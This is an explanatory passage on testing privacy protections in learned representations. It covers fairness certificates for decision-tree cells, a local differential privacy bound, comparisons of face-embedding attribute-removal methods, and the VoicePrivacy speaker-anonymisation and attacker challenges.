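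Jovanović and colleagues form the cells with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits people by one feature at a time. They choose splits that separate the task labels while keeping the mix of groups in each cell as even as possible. On a health dataset with age as the hidden attribute, one of their representations gave 79.3% task accuracy. The rate of positive predictions differed between age groups by 26.2 points, and the certified limit on that difference for any classifier was 39.1 points. They trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, including 12 designed to treat the age groups as differently as possible, and all stayed below the limit.

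The best task accuracy with cells was within 1.5 points of the accuracy on the original data, but the certificates can be loose. For one health prediction task, the certified limit was 0.73 for a representation whose measured gap was at most 0.20. Such a limit is still valid but offers little reassurance.

Earlier certificates depended on assumptions that a data holder can't easily check. Jovanović and colleagues mention one that requires the data to follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and others that hold only against recipients who use kernel models. Their own certificate needs no such assumptions, but the test sample must come from the same population as the people in the release. It also holds only for the named attribute, and only against an attacker with no other information about the person's group.

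An encoder that adds noise can get a certificate from its design, without any test data. If it satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε, in the base-2 form used earlier, then for any binary attribute

Adv(Z) ≤ (2^ε − 1)/(2^ε + 1).

The limit is 1/3 at ε = 1 and about 0.035 at ε = 0.1. It holds for every population and every binary attribute, but it also applies to recipients trying to predict a binary task label.

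### Faces: different methods under one test

Öztürk and colleagues trained their own method, TEMPER, and ten earlier ones on the same dataset of face photographs, then tested them on people from other datasets. TEMPER reduces each embedding to fewer numbers with a linear map. It starts from the embedding's leading principal components and trains the map to make an attribute classifier uncertain, while keeping photographs of the same person similar.

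Usefulness here is the match rate, the share of matching pairs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Without any removal, the match rate was 97.6%, and the best attacker predicted gender with 96.0% accuracy and ethnicity, in four groups, with 90.0%. The table shows the best match rate for several methods once the attackers' accuracy was near chance.

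| Method | Gender accuracy at most 52.5% | Ethnicity accuracy at most 27.5% |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 79.6% |
| FaRM | 76.7% | not reached |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | not reached |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 20.8% |
| Leading principal components only | 5.1% | 37.3% |

The last row is a control that uses no attribute labels and keeps only the embedding's leading principal components. Any such reduction removes some information about gender, so a method that uses labels should at least do better than the control. Several published methods didn't. For ethnicity, the control beat Multi-IVE, which uses the labels to choose which components to remove.

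The results for ethnicity also depended heavily on the attacker's auxiliary data. Öztürk and colleagues split the test data into two halves with no people in common, then trained attackers on one half and tested them on the other. For one version of TEMPER, the attackers' accuracy on ethnicity rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. None of the versions tested this way stayed within the 27.5% limit, though the two best came close, at 28.7% and 30.0%. Accuracy on gender stayed near chance for one version and rose to 53.6% for another. The 79.6% in the table therefore measures protection only against attackers whose training photographs came from elsewhere.

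Even the gender result applies only to people the attacker hasn't seen before. An embedding that reliably identifies someone also determines that person's gender, so it can't be independent of gender. An attacker who has another embedding of the same person and a record of their gender can match the two embeddings and look up the gender.

### Speech: separate teams attack

Öztürk and colleagues designed both TEMPER and the attackers that tested it. Speech researchers have tried giving these jobs to different teams. In the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, participants built systems that hide a speaker's identity by replacing the voice in a recording while keeping the words and the emotion. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 36 systems and the standard attack on them.

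The attacker has some known recordings of each speaker and a copy of the anonymisation system. It anonymises those recordings, then judges whether a new anonymised recording comes from the same speaker. The score is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning* (2025) explains that 0% means the attacker identified every recording and 50% means it was guessing. At this threshold, the gap between the true and false positive rates is one minus twice the equal error rate.

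On unprotected speech, the equal error rate was 4.6%, a gap of 0.91. Six systems raised the error rate to at least 40%, a gap of 0.2 or less. But the standard attacker had a fixed architecture that nobody had tuned for each system.

*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) had other teams try to build better attacks on seven systems, including four of the six strongest. Eleven teams submitted 55 sets of results. The best attacks lowered the equal error rate by 7 to 18 points, depending on the system, and changed the ranking of the systems. Most of the winning attacks adapted a large existing speaker recognition model to the anonymised recordings. The best systems still kept the equal error rate above 25%, so they offered some protection, but an equal error rate of 25% already corresponds to a gap of 0.5.

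The 21,650 test pairs of recordings and speakers came from only 40 people reading English audiobooks, so the pairs were not independent. Averages also hid differences between speakers. Against the standard attacker, one system had an equal error rate of 34% for women and 20% for men, which corresponds to gaps of 0.32 and 0.6.
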